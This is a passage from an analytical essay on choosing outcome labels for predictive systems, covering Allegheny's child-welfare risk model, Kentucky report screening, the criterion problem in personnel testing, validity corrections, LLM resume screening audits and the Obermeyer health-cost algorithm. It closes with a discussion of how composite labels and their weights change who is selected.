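The designers looked for such evidence in hospitals. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated scores for children reported to the county before it introduced the tool. They linked these children to records from Pittsburgh's main children's hospital and compared how often they were treated for injuries of any kind, injuries from abuse, and self-harm. Children the model put at the highest risk of placement had much higher rates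 of all three than children with low scores.

This is a good test of convergent validity because it compares the scores with doctors' records. The criticism of rearrest was that comparing one arrest-based measure with another proves little. If the scores reflected only caseworkers' habits, they should have had little relation to how often children were hurt. The result is serious evidence against the claim that the model predicts only the agency's behavior.

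However, it supports a weaker conclusion than the county needs. Doctors must report suspected abuse, so an injury can lead directly to an investigation and a placement, and the two sets of records are not fully independent. Poverty could also explain the association. Children in poor neighborhoods have more accidents, for reasons such as traffic and bad housing, and their families have more contact with public agencies. A score that only identified poor families could therefore be associated with injuries too. The association with injuries from abuse is harder to explain this way, but deciding that an injury was abuse also takes judgment, and doctors may suspect some parents more readily than others.

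Neglect makes up a large part of the referrals that the tool scores, but much of it never brings a child to a hospital. A six-year-old who is often left alone overnight may have no injury for a doctor to record. The hospital comparison is therefore most informative about physical violence and least informative about the cases where people disagree most about whether a child is unsafe.

As with psychiatrists' predictions of violence, there can be many false alarms even when the high-scoring and low-scoring groups differ greatly. If 4 percent of high-scoring children and 1 percent of low-scoring children later need treatment for an injury, 96 percent of the high-scoring children do not. Some of those children may suffer in other ways, and others may be safe. The comparison also does not show whether an investigation would have prevented the injuries.

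### Values in the score

Even with a perfect label, the county would have other choices to make. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues argued that many technical details of the Allegheny tool are policy decisions. They looked at which facts the developers used as features, how the developers combined children's risks into one household score, and how the county treated the highest scores.

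Giving a referral the score of its highest-risk child is one such choice. Suppose every child has a 10 percent chance of scoring in the top tenth, and siblings' scores are unrelated. A household with one child then has a 10 percent chance of a top-tenth score, and a household with four children has a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴). Siblings' scores are in fact related, so the real gap would be smaller, but larger families would still tend to score higher. The county can defend this choice by arguing that one child in danger is enough to justify a visit. Someone who cares more about intrusion into family life could prefer an average, and data on placements could not settle the disagreement.

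Gerchick and colleagues also objected to features that record whether a person has ever been in contact with a system such as the county jail. A mother who was in jail ten years ago cannot change that fact, however well she looks after her children now. Such a feature may improve the predictions, but it is hard to explain to her, especially if she doesn't know that the score exists. In an Associated Press story republished by the Pulitzer Center, Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, said that many people do not know that the county uses the tool, and that families should have all the information in their file.

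Concern about racial disparities contributed to Oregon's decision to withdraw a tool modeled on Allegheny's. In Allegheny itself, however, Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. They also analyzed false positives and false negatives and concluded that children in both groups were probably better off. The finding about the gaps does not depend on whether placement measures danger, but the conclusion about children's welfare is less secure because counting false positives requires treating some recorded outcome as the truth.

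### What families and workers would rather know

The county's call screeners had a different complaint about the label. Anna Kawakami and colleagues, who observed and interviewed them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), found that the screeners were trying to judge whether a child was safe now and saw that the tool instead predicted placement over the next two years. Missouri's manual draws the same distinction between safety and risk. A teenager may be in no immediate danger but have a high chance of eventually entering foster care, while a baby whose parents have no history with any agency may be in great danger now.

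A defender could argue that screeners can already learn about immediate danger from the caller, so a long-term prediction adds to what they know. That is a reasonable argument for using the score as extra information, but a poor one for making it the default. The county made it the default for the highest-risk referrals, which staff had to investigate unless a supervisor overrode the rule.

For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Logan Stapleton and colleagues held seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that predictive models would preserve or worsen existing problems. They suggested using data to support families, and also proposed remedies that involve little or no technology. The participants were too few to represent all affected families, but their suggestions point to a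 different label. An agency that wants to help needs to know which families would benefit from childcare, rent money or treatment, and a high chance of placement doesn't show that any of these would work.

Caseworkers' judgments are another possible source of labels, and some researchers have proposed training models on decisions that caseworkers make consistently. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, however, compares a risk assessment form adopted in more than 30 US states with the notes of caseworkers who filled it in, and finds that the scores did not match what the same workers had written about the family's risk. A developer who trained a model on the form would have clean data that misrepresented the caseworkers' judgments.

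### How workers read the scores

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed word-for-word transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers decided whether to intervene in families. The workers paid attention to extreme risk scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range.

This is sensible in one respect, since a middling score gives little reason to change one's mind, but it also means that errors in the label do most damage at the top of the scale. Workers may hardly notice if a family scores 12 out of 20 instead of 9 because the agency knows it well, but if the same history raises another family from 16 to 20, the score may dominate the discussion. Testing how well a label works on average could miss this, so an agency should look separately at the families with the highest scores. Transcripts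 are limited evidence of a score's influence, because a worker may be influenced by it without mentioning it.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, found that senior workers were far more likely than others to send referrals for investigation, even when the scores and other recorded facts were the same. Less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Staff turnover could therefore change who gets investigated, and so change the records that developers use for the next model. The difference alone doesn't show which group protects children better, because senior workers may notice dangers that the score misses or may simply be more cautious.

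### Reports that nobody investigates

When screeners decide not to investigate, the agency usually learns little more about the child. Screeners turn away more than half of referrals. CWLA's *Kentucky's Children* (2026) reports that Kentucky accepted 44,353 of its 91,234 referrals in 2024, or 49 percent. The national figure was similar, at 47.1 percent of about 4.4 million referrals, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

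The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a memorandum published by legislative committee staff in October 2026, describes how the state screens reports of child maltreatment. Department staff enter each report in a structured tool, which can screen it out automatically or recommend a decision for workers to review. The memorandum gives 2025 figures on who made the reports and where the department sent them. These figures describe how the department handled reports, but they cannot show whether the children in the rejected reports were safe, because nobody checked on those children.

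Staff can reject a report without thinking it is false. Under its *C2.3 Acceptance Criteria*, the Kentucky Department for Community Based Services accepts reports about someone who is not a caretaker only if they allege human trafficking or female genital mutilation. If a stranger attacks a child, the case goes to the police. Agencies elsewhere in the country also screen out reports that contain too little information to act on, according to Child Welfare Monitor. A developer who treated the child in every rejected report as safe would be mixing unfounded complaints with crimes that belong to another agency and dangers that a caller described badly.

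Jefferson County, Kentucky, received 19,372 reports in fiscal year 2024 and accepted 4,788, according to Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025). Investigators substantiated 15 percent of the accepted reports, or about 718. The share they would have substantiated if they had investigated every report is unknown. It would be 3.7 percent if none of the 14,584 rejected reports had any substance, and 79 percent if all of them did. If screeners reject weaker reports than they accept, which is a reasonable assumption, the upper limit falls to 15 percent. This narrower range still allows for anything from no missed cases to almost 2,200. It also doesn't capture danger that investigators overlook, because "substantiated" is itself an agency's finding.

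Some missed cases come to light when a child dies. Ladd (2026), in *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk*, reports that every year dozens of children die or nearly die after the state screened out an earlier report about them. If the number were 50, that would be about one for every 900 referrals the state rejects in a year. This ratio is rough because the earlier report may be several years old and one child may be the subject of several reports. It still shows why these deaths and near-deaths are weak evidence about which other rejected reports deserved a visit, even though they are strong evidence that something went wrong in particular cases.

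The committee's staff also list common criticisms of Kentucky's process, including that the department does not link repeated reports. Where that is true, it would weaken a label like the one in Allegheny's first model, because a second report about the same child could look like a first report about a new one. According to the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services, the state's published totals include rejected reports and may count a family more than once, so they do not show how many different families people reported. LegiList's *HB 329* (2026) shows that a bill to set record-keeping requirements for such reports was in committee in February 2026.

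Better records would help, but an agency would still have to investigate some of the reports it normally rejects to learn about them. It could investigate a small random sample and use the results to estimate how many children in danger it is missing. This would mean intrusive visits to families it would otherwise have left alone, which many people would find hard to justify for the sake of data.

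### Leaving a child at home or removing them

A complete record of every injury and every night without food would fix many of the problems with using placement as a label. A developer could then predict harm to children directly, without confusing families in danger with families the agency knows well. The developer could also count children whom a safety plan protected at home.

Even a complete record would not show how a removed child would have fared at home, or how a child left at home would have fared in foster care. Economists have estimated the average effect of removal by comparing children assigned to investigators who remove children readily with those assigned to investigators who seldom do, much as other studies compare defendants randomly assigned to strict and lenient judges. Joseph Doyle (2007) used this method in Illinois and found that children in borderline cases, especially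 older ones, tended to do better if they stayed at home. Max Gross and Jason Baron (2022) used it in Michigan and found that foster care improved children's safety and their results at school. Both findings may be right, because foster care and the help available to families differ between places and over time. Both apply only to cases on which investigators would disagree, so they provide little evidence about children whom every investigator would remove.

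Even with both outcomes known, people would disagree about what counts as harm. The Kentucky committee's staff also list the criticism that the state's screening does not distinguish neglect from poverty. Missouri's manual tells workers not to count unmet needs as a threat if the main cause is poverty and the caregiver is willing to accept help. A child can be just as hungry whether or not those conditions are met, so the rule reflects a judgment that the state should respond to poverty with help instead of blame. Lawmakers could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

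The harms then have to be weighed against each other, as in pretrial detention, but here the same child bears both. Let a be the chance of serious harm if the child stays at home and b the chance of serious harm in foster care. Let H be how bad that harm would be, and R how bad it is for the child to lose their home, which happens in every removal. Removal is better for the child only if

(a − b) × H > R

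If a is 20 percent and b is 5 percent, removal is justified when the serious harm would be more than about 7 times as bad as losing the home. Most people would accept that a fracture or rape is that much worse, but nobody would accept it of a missed dental appointment.

The comparison changes if the agency can help the family instead. If daily visits and a relative who moves in would reduce the chance of harm at home from 20 percent to 8 percent, removal would lower it by only 3 more percentage points. To justify removal, the harm would then have to be about 33 times as bad as losing the home, assuming the visits themselves do the child no harm. Missouri's rule of using the least intrusive step that controls the threat follows the same reasoning. A caseworker applying it needs to know how dangerous the home is now, how dangerous it would be with help, and how dangerous foster care would be.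 A score for the chance of placement does not estimate any of these.

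## Merit

Colleges and employers that select on merit do not agree on what they are looking for, whereas courts and child protection agencies at least agree that they are trying to prevent harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) describes a meritocracy as a society in which people have influence on the basis of merit, "whatever that means", and quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that the idea "may have many virtues, but clarity is not one of them".

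### Four meanings of merit

Suppose that four people apply for the last place at a medical school. Each has the strongest claim under a different meaning of merit.

| Meaning | Strongest applicant | What the school needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Past achievement | Ana won a national chemistry prize | Her record |
| Present ability | Ben has the highest mark on a hard test | His test result |
| Expected contribution | Carla will probably work for decades in a town that has no doctor | A prediction |
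| Desert | Dev earned good grades while caring for his sick father | How hard he worked, and against what obstacles |

Only Carla's claim depends on a prediction. If the school values prizes or test marks as signs of future success, it is really selecting on expected contribution.

*Justice and the Meritocratic State* argues that a just society gives citizens what they deserve. It cites research finding that people across cultures and political views want rewards to reflect merit. But people who would choose Ana and people who would choose Dev could all support that principle.

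### Sen's argument

In "Merit and Justice" (2000), Sen argues that merit has no fixed content. The argument has four steps:

1. A main reason to reward merit is to encourage actions that have good results.
2. Which results are good depends on what a society values.
3. So nobody can say which actions have merit until someone has chosen the results to value.
4. A society may value low inequality as well as wealth or knowledge. If it does, an action's effect on inequality is part of its merit.

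Merit is therefore not a fixed quantity that a society has to trade off against equality. If the medical school mainly wants discoveries, Ana may have the most merit, and if it wants doctors in places that lack them, Carla does. Sen also warns against assuming that people deserve a reward because it works as an incentive. High pay may be necessary to attract people into surgery even if surgeons don't deserve more than nurses.

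Competence does not depend on anyone's values once someone has defined the task, but defining the task involves choosing which results count. People who disagree about social justice can still check together whether a pilot can land safely in a crosswind. But one interpreter may reproduce every hesitation in a witness's answer while another gives a clear summary. The first is better for a trial and the second for a business meeting, so a test of "interpreting ability" could not rank them unless someone decided which job matters.

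Competence also may not be enough to decide who gets a job. If 40 pilots can all land safely and an airline has 10 vacancies, it needs another reason to choose among them, or a lottery. So the reply works for an employer who has an agreed task and wants to know who can do it, but it does not justify treating merit as a general quality that some applicants have more of than others.

### The criterion problem

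Psychologists who design selection tests faced a similar difficulty long before Sen wrote about it. They call it the criterion problem, because the hard part is finding a good criterion for a test to predict.

Robert Thorndike, a psychologist who worked on the US Army Air Forces' testing program in the Second World War, distinguished the ultimate criterion, which is the final goal of selection, from measures available sooner. For a bombardier, the ultimate criterion was to hit the chosen target with every bomb in combat. An immediate criterion might be passing the first stage of training, and an intermediate one a commander's rating. Thorndike held that a complete ultimate criterion is never available. Combat records were patchy, and the goal had several parts, since a bombardier also had to fire a gun. People have to choose the ultimate criterion by reasoning, because no data can show what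 the final goal should be.

Thorndike distinguishes two kinds of error in a criterion. Random errors weaken its correlation with a test, and researchers can partly make up for this by studying more people. Stable but irrelevant influences on the criterion are more serious, because a test can look successful by predicting them. For example, a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school well but be useless for choosing good gunners.

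The wartime evidence suggests that success in training may be a weak predictor of success in combat. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes an experiment in which the Army Air Forces sent 1,311 men to pilot training regardless of their test scores. Slightly more than 70 percent failed, including everyone in the lowest of nine score groups and 24 percent of those in the highest. Few employers learn how the people they would have rejected perform, so this was unusually good evidence that the tests predicted success in training.

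Navy psychologists then looked for a measure of success in combat. They asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would be glad to fly with and two they would not. None of the tests predicted these choices well. The Army Air Forces had similar results with other measures, including photographs of bomb strikes.

The tests may still have had some value for combat. The weakest candidates had already failed training, so the remaining pilots differed less from one another, and pilots may have named their friends. But the tests' success in training was not enough to show that they picked out good combat pilots.

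In 1964 the psychologist Rains Wallace complained that researchers still concentrated "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate". Sixty years later, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists who had a similar habit.

### Ratings, sales, retention and clients

The most common criterion outside the military is a supervisor's rating. According to the National Research Council, researchers use ratings because they are cheap, easy to obtain and plausible to employers. Supervisors tend to be too generous, to give most workers similar ratings, and to let a general impression of a worker affect how they rate unrelated qualities. For decades, researchers tried to fix this with better forms, such as scales that describe a specific behavior at each point, but the results were disappointing.

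Supervisors agree with one another only moderately. Researchers long put the correlation between two supervisors' ratings at about 0.52, as *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* notes. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combines 132 samples and estimates it at 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers. If ratings are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.65 means that two supervisors would rank a random pair of workers in the same order about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

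Agreement among supervisors also doesn't guarantee that their ratings are accurate. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which only 20 to 30 percent of the variation in ratings comes from the person rated. Much of the rest comes from the raters, such as how strict they are or how they get on with a particular worker. Even the part attributed to the person rated can include prejudices that supervisors share. If every supervisor in a company favors people who stay late, their ratings will agree more closely, and a test that predicts staying late will seem to predict good work.

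Employers have other records to choose from. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, lists output, speed of promotion and length of service as measurable aspects of success. *E pluribus unum*, a reply to Foster and colleagues, argues that ratings neither are nor should be the primary criterion and favors measuring performance by several methods.

Sales figures do not depend on a supervisor's opinion. But someone who sells in a rich district may outsell a better colleague in a poor one, and someone who pressures customers into contracts they later regret may sell the most. An employer can deal with the first problem by comparing people within the same district, but to deal with the second it must decide how much it cares about customers' regrets.

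Retention, or how long a worker stays, matters to an employer that spends a lot on training. It is a poor measure of how well someone works, because good workers get better offers elsewhere. A model that predicts who will stay may favor people who can't find other jobs.

Client ratings include information that managers often lack, such as whether a nurse was kind. They also reflect prices, waiting times and the clients' prejudices. A physiotherapist who assigns painful exercises may get lower ratings than one who gives pleasant massages, even if the exercises work better.

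### What a validity coefficient means

Employers and test publishers often defend a test by citing its validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and a criterion. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a widely used summary that gave tests of general cognitive ability a validity of 0.51 for job performance. The average correlation in the underlying data was 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

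One correction was for unreliable ratings. Random errors in the ratings lower a correlation, so researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, the calculation is:

0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36

Oddly, the method gives a higher corrected validity when supervisors agree less. A reliability of 0.52 would give 0.39, and a reliability of 0.65 would give 0.35. This makes sense if supervisors disagree only because of random error, but the method does not correct for errors they share.

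The other correction concerned selective labels. Employers can observe the job performance only of people they hired. If they hired people for high test scores, the scores vary less among workers than among applicants, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Psychologists call this range restriction. Hunter corrected for it by raising the correlation a further 42 percent, from 0.36 to 0.51.

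In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed that this increase was much too large. The employers in these studies had not used the test scores to hire anyone, and most of the people tested were current employees hired by some other method. That method would have had to correlate at least 0.80 with the test to shrink the range of scores as much as Hunter assumed, but the highest correlations the researchers found between different methods were around 0.50. They dropped the correction, added more studies and got an estimate of 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the figure for data from this century at 0.22.

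| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | How often the higher scorer is also the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Assessment center (simulated work exercises) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 59% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The last column compares random pairs of applicants using the 2022 estimates. The comparison assumes normal distributions and, more doubtfully, that ratings would measure performance if they had no random error.

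A test with a correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 percent of the variation in supervisors' ratings. Foster and colleagues think such figures make tests look worse than they are, because applicants have not yet met their future supervisors and no test could predict how the two will get on. If only 20 to 30 percent of the variation comes from the person rated, the test accounts for 13 to 20 percent of what it could predict. *Operational validity correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* defends the usual coefficients against this proposed adjustment.

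Neither method of calculation shows whether the ratings measure good work. Wang, Myeong and Oswald's *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart* argues that employers should improve the ratings first, by analyzing what each job requires and training supervisors to rate it. This is sensible, but past research on ratings gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

By the formula given earlier for how correlations carry over, if a test correlates 0.31 with ratings and ratings correlate 0.80 with a worker's real contribution, the test's correlation with contribution could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.82. A strongly negative value is unlikely for most tests, but the evidence against it has to come from something other than the ratings.

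The best such evidence is often the content of the test. In a work sample, applicants do part of the job, such as repairing an engine. Sackett and colleagues estimate the validity of work samples at 0.33, barely higher than that of cognitive tests. But a garage could much more easily explain to a rejected mechanic why it tests applicants on repairing engines than on completing number series.

### First-year grades

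First-year grades have some advantages as a label for admissions. They are available early, combine the judgments of several teachers, and are not a copy of the college's past admissions decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* points out that a model trained on past decisions inherits the limitations of the people who made them.

A student's grades depend partly on which courses they choose. Suppose the average grade is 2.8 in engineering and 3.4 in communications, and a student in each program earns the average. A model trained on their grades will count the communications student as more successful and rank similar applicants higher. A college can reduce this error by comparing students who took the same course, but it can't eliminate the error, because an average student in a course full of excellent ones may be better than the top student in another course.

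Rejected applicants have no grades at the college that rejected them. Suppose a college admits 1,000 of 5,000 applicants and 50 of the 1,000 fail their first year. If it had admitted everyone, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 1 percent (50 of 5,000) to 81 percent (4,050 of 5,000). This range is much wider than for a court that detains 30 percent of defendants, because a selective college rejects most of its applicants. Many rejected applicants study elsewhere, and their grades there give some evidence of how they would have done, but a 3.5 at one college may mean something different from a 3.5 at another.

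The admitted students are also a misleading sample. A college usually admits someone with low test scores only if they have another strength, such as an outstanding essay or years of hard work, and that strength may help them do well. A developer who looks only at admitted students could then conclude that test scores hardly matter, even if they matter a lot among all applicants.

Researchers have long known about the weaknesses of grades. *Procedures in employment psychology* recounts that the first studies of college selection used course marks as the criterion, and that the marks usually proved to be an inadequate measure of what students were accomplishing. *The criterion problem* (1980) reviewed many kinds of measures of success in graduate school.

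A better measure of learning would still omit other things a university wants from its students, such as original research or a career teaching in a poor district. The National Research Council warns that if medical school entrance exams cover only scientific knowledge and not clinical skill, medical research may prosper while ordinary patients get worse care.

First-year grades are easiest to defend as a sign of whether someone can manage the work. A rejected applicant could understand why a college would not admit a person who would almost certainly fail. It would be much harder to explain to the applicant why the college should prefer someone with a predicted average of 3.7 to someone with 3.6.

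### Hiring systems with no stated label

Many employers now ask general-purpose language models to screen resumes, often without adapting them to the task. Such a model learns to predict text, and its developers usually train it further on judgments of its answers. This training does not ordinarily use records of how the applicants the model ranks performed at work. An employer who asks the model for the best candidates has therefore not chosen a prediction label.

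*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares how well several language models and Match Score, a model built for hiring, judge the "fit" between a resume and a job. Fit could mean that an applicant has the listed skills, that a recruiter would call them, or that they would do the job well. These definitions can favor different people, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret until someone has chosen a definition.

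Researchers who test resume-screening models have trouble finding correct answers to compare the models' choices with. Castleman and Shen (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by constructing resumes for particular jobs so that one candidate was clearly better qualified than another. Many models could not consistently choose the better one, and a model that cannot recognize clear cases should not be used to rank people. But even a model that passed the test would still have to compare an applicant who has more experience with one who has better training, and that comparison has no correct answer until the employer decides what it wants.

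*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit published in November, found that the order of the resumes affected the choice, though order has nothing to do with merit under any definition. When four models each compared two resumes, all of them chose the stronger one significantly more often if it came second.

The audit also compared each model's 0-to-100 scores with its yes-or-no shortlisting decisions. The cutoff that best matched those decisions ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for another. A cutoff of 60 would therefore be stricter than the first model's decisions and more lenient than the second's. The audit recommends that employers calibrate a model for each job, perhaps with a small pilot study. A pilot could show whether the model finds people with the right qualifications, but the employer would first have to say which qualifications matter and how much.

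In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models acted as hiring managers and evaluated candidates' completed questionnaires. They rated no candidate "Not Recommended", and two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat, gave every candidate the same top rating. Newer models have replaced both and may distinguish more sharply between candidates, but a sharper ranking is no easier to justify without a definition of the quality being ranked.

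Courts may force employers and software companies to say more about how they define merit. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, June 2026) reports that Workday, a maker of widely used human resources software, must face claims that its AI unlawfully weeded out applicants at other companies. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not establish that the claims are true. US employers can generally defend a test that screens out one group more than another by showing that it is related to the job, but an employer that only asked a model to find the best people would have little evidence of this.

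### A surgeon, a poet and a police officer

A label seems most defensible for the surgeon, at least for a particular operation. Nearly everyone agrees that patients should survive and avoid serious complications, and hospitals can record both. But they have to adjust the results for how sick the patients were, or the surgeons who take the hardest cases will look the worst.

Small numbers are a problem even with perfect adjustment. Suppose 2 percent of patients normally die after an operation and each surgeon performs 200. An average surgeon would expect 4 deaths, but about one in 20 average surgeons would have 8 or more by chance alone. A hospital could reasonably use such a record to decide whose work to examine more closely, but not to dismiss someone automatically.

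Patients' survival is also much harder to use as a label for choosing medical students, because the students won't have surgical results for a decade or more. The National Research Council observed in 1991 that very little was known about what makes a good doctor. A medical school would have to predict something it could measure sooner, such as exam results, and then show that it had some connection to patients' survival.

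No recorded outcome seems to be a defensible label for a poet's merit. Sales measure popularity, and prizes measure the taste of judges at one time. Emily Dickinson wrote nearly 1,800 poems, but only about ten were published in her lifetime, so a model trained to predict publication would have rated her a failure. A prize committee doesn't need a forecast, because it can read the poems. A foundation that wants to support future work has to guess, but it can explain its guess more convincingly by pointing to the poems than by citing predicted sales.

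The police officer example best fits Sen's argument. A town that wants strict enforcement may admire an officer who makes many arrests, while a town that wants public trust may prefer one who calms a fight without arresting anyone. The second officer's success might not appear in any record. Complaints are a poor substitute, because they depend on the neighborhood an officer patrols and on whether residents think complaining does any good.

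A police department could defend a narrower label, such as a finding that an officer used unlawful force. Both towns should want to avoid hiring people who will do that. Records of these findings would miss many incidents, and a low predicted risk would not show that someone would be a good officer. The prediction could justify a closer look at some applicants, but not a ranking of the rest.

### If every outcome were known

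A complete record of what people did would help the surgeon's hospital most, since the hospital already knows what it wants to measure. The record would also let a sales manager separate honest sales from regretted ones, and let a police department count the fights an officer calmed. The record would not show how rejected applicants would have performed.

Colleges also don't know how admitted students would have done elsewhere. Suppose a college could know how two applicants would score on a test at age 22, both if admitted and if rejected. One would score 90 if admitted and 85 if rejected, and the other 75 if admitted and 50 if rejected.

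A college that wants the most accomplished graduates should admit the first applicant, and one that wants to teach people as much as possible should admit the second. A college that also thinks hard work deserves a reward might choose either, depending on how hard each applicant has worked to get this far.

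## Combining several outcomes into one label

A college may want graduates who have accomplished a lot and graduates who have learned a lot, and no single recorded outcome covers both aims. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for the problem that arises when a label leaves out things decision-makers care about. One response is to predict several outcomes at once. A developer gives each outcome a weight, adds up the weighted outcomes, and trains a model to predict the total, which is a composite label. For outcomes x₁ to xₖ with weights w₁ to wₖ, the label is:

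y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

One argument for a composite is that averaging several records reduces the effect of errors peculiar to any one of them. If four records measure the same thing and each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Another argument for a composite is that it puts trade-offs in writing. A college has to decide, for example, how many grade points two years of caring for a sick parent are worth. A rejected applicant can dispute that number, but only if the college publishes it. Social media companies rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted behaviors, such as likes and comments. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that Twitter published its weights, but TikTok's formula became known through leaked documents.

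### The health-care index

The best evidence for changing a label in this way comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm described earlier, which chose patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their care. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The health system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

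The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. All the patients had insurance, but some had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Earlier research suggests that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. A more accurate model of costs would have reproduced the same gap.

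The researchers then trained three models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows who was in the top 3 percent of scores under each model.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
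| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer later repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced cost with a composite of health and cost and kept the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

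This is strong evidence for replacing cost as the label, but weaker evidence for combining outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues do not report the same figure for a label based on health alone, and such a label might have reduced the gap further. They also measured the gap in chronic conditions, so a label that included health was likely to do well. The reason to keep cost in the index is that the program was partly meant to save money.

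Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to build better health measures into a future version of the product. Their published result comes from a test on existing records, so it does not show that any patient received better care. Researchers have since studied biased labels more generally. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) combines real rearrest records with simulated reoffending to study how a biased label affects which features a developer should include. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proposes modeling the relationship between the recorded outcome and the true one. Such methods can correct a label only to the extent that someone understands how it differs from the true outcome.

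Health need was an easier construct than dangerousness, child safety or merit. The researchers could compare costs with diagnoses and laboratory results, but courts have no similar test for dangerousness. The hospital recorded costs and illnesses for patients whether or not they entered the program, whereas nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Most people would also agree that a patient with uncontrolled diabetes and kidney failure needs more care than a patient with neither. Offering a nurse's help to someone who does not need it also does far less harm than jailing someone who is not dangerous.

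The index was still an imperfect measure of health, because a count of chronic conditions can give high blood pressure the same value as heart failure. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single, precise way to measure health. The program also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, which cannot be determined from costs or diagnoses.

### Records that share a bias

Averaging reduces errors only if they are at least partly unrelated. Suppose that police watch one neighborhood closely, so that four records (arrests, charges, convictions and probation violations) all overstate how dangerous its residents are by the same amount, b. Each record then equals the true level plus b plus a random error, and their average is:

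true level + b + average random error

If each random error has a standard deviation of 1, averaging four records would reduce it to 0.5, and averaging 100 would reduce it to 0.1. But b stays the same however many records the developer adds. The composite would do better on a reliability test but be just as unfair to the residents. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* suggests researchers have paid too little attention to biased labels because they often assume a proxy differs from the truth only by random noise.

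Combining records helps more if their biases differ. If one record overstates danger by b and another has no bias, a composite with equal weights overstates it by half of b. The illness records in the health index probably diluted the bias in the cost records in this way. But the two kinds of records may also share some bias. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes as its label. The model underestimated risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health, and fewer visits can lead to both lower costs and missed diagnoses.

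The labels for each of the three constructs often come from the same source. New reports, investigations and foster placements all pass through the child protection agency. The same manager may decide a worker's rating, promotion and pay. A developer could get at least some independent information by combining foster placements with hospital records of injuries, or managers' ratings with customers' repeat orders.

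### How the weights change the result

Suppose an employer hiring a salesperson wants both high sales and satisfied customers. A model predicts both outcomes for three candidates, in standard deviations from the average applicant. Erin scores 2.0 for sales and −1.0 for satisfaction, Femi scores 0.6 for both, and Grace scores −1.0 for sales and 1.8 for satisfaction.

| Weight on sales | Weight on satisfaction | Erin | Femi | Grace | Hired |
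|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.60 | −0.16 | Erin |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Femi |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.96 | Grace |

Femi comes first only if the weight on sales is between about 0.43 and 0.53. Two managers who both think the outcomes matter about equally, but choose weights of 0.50 and 0.55, would hire different people. Better predictions would not help them choose a weight.

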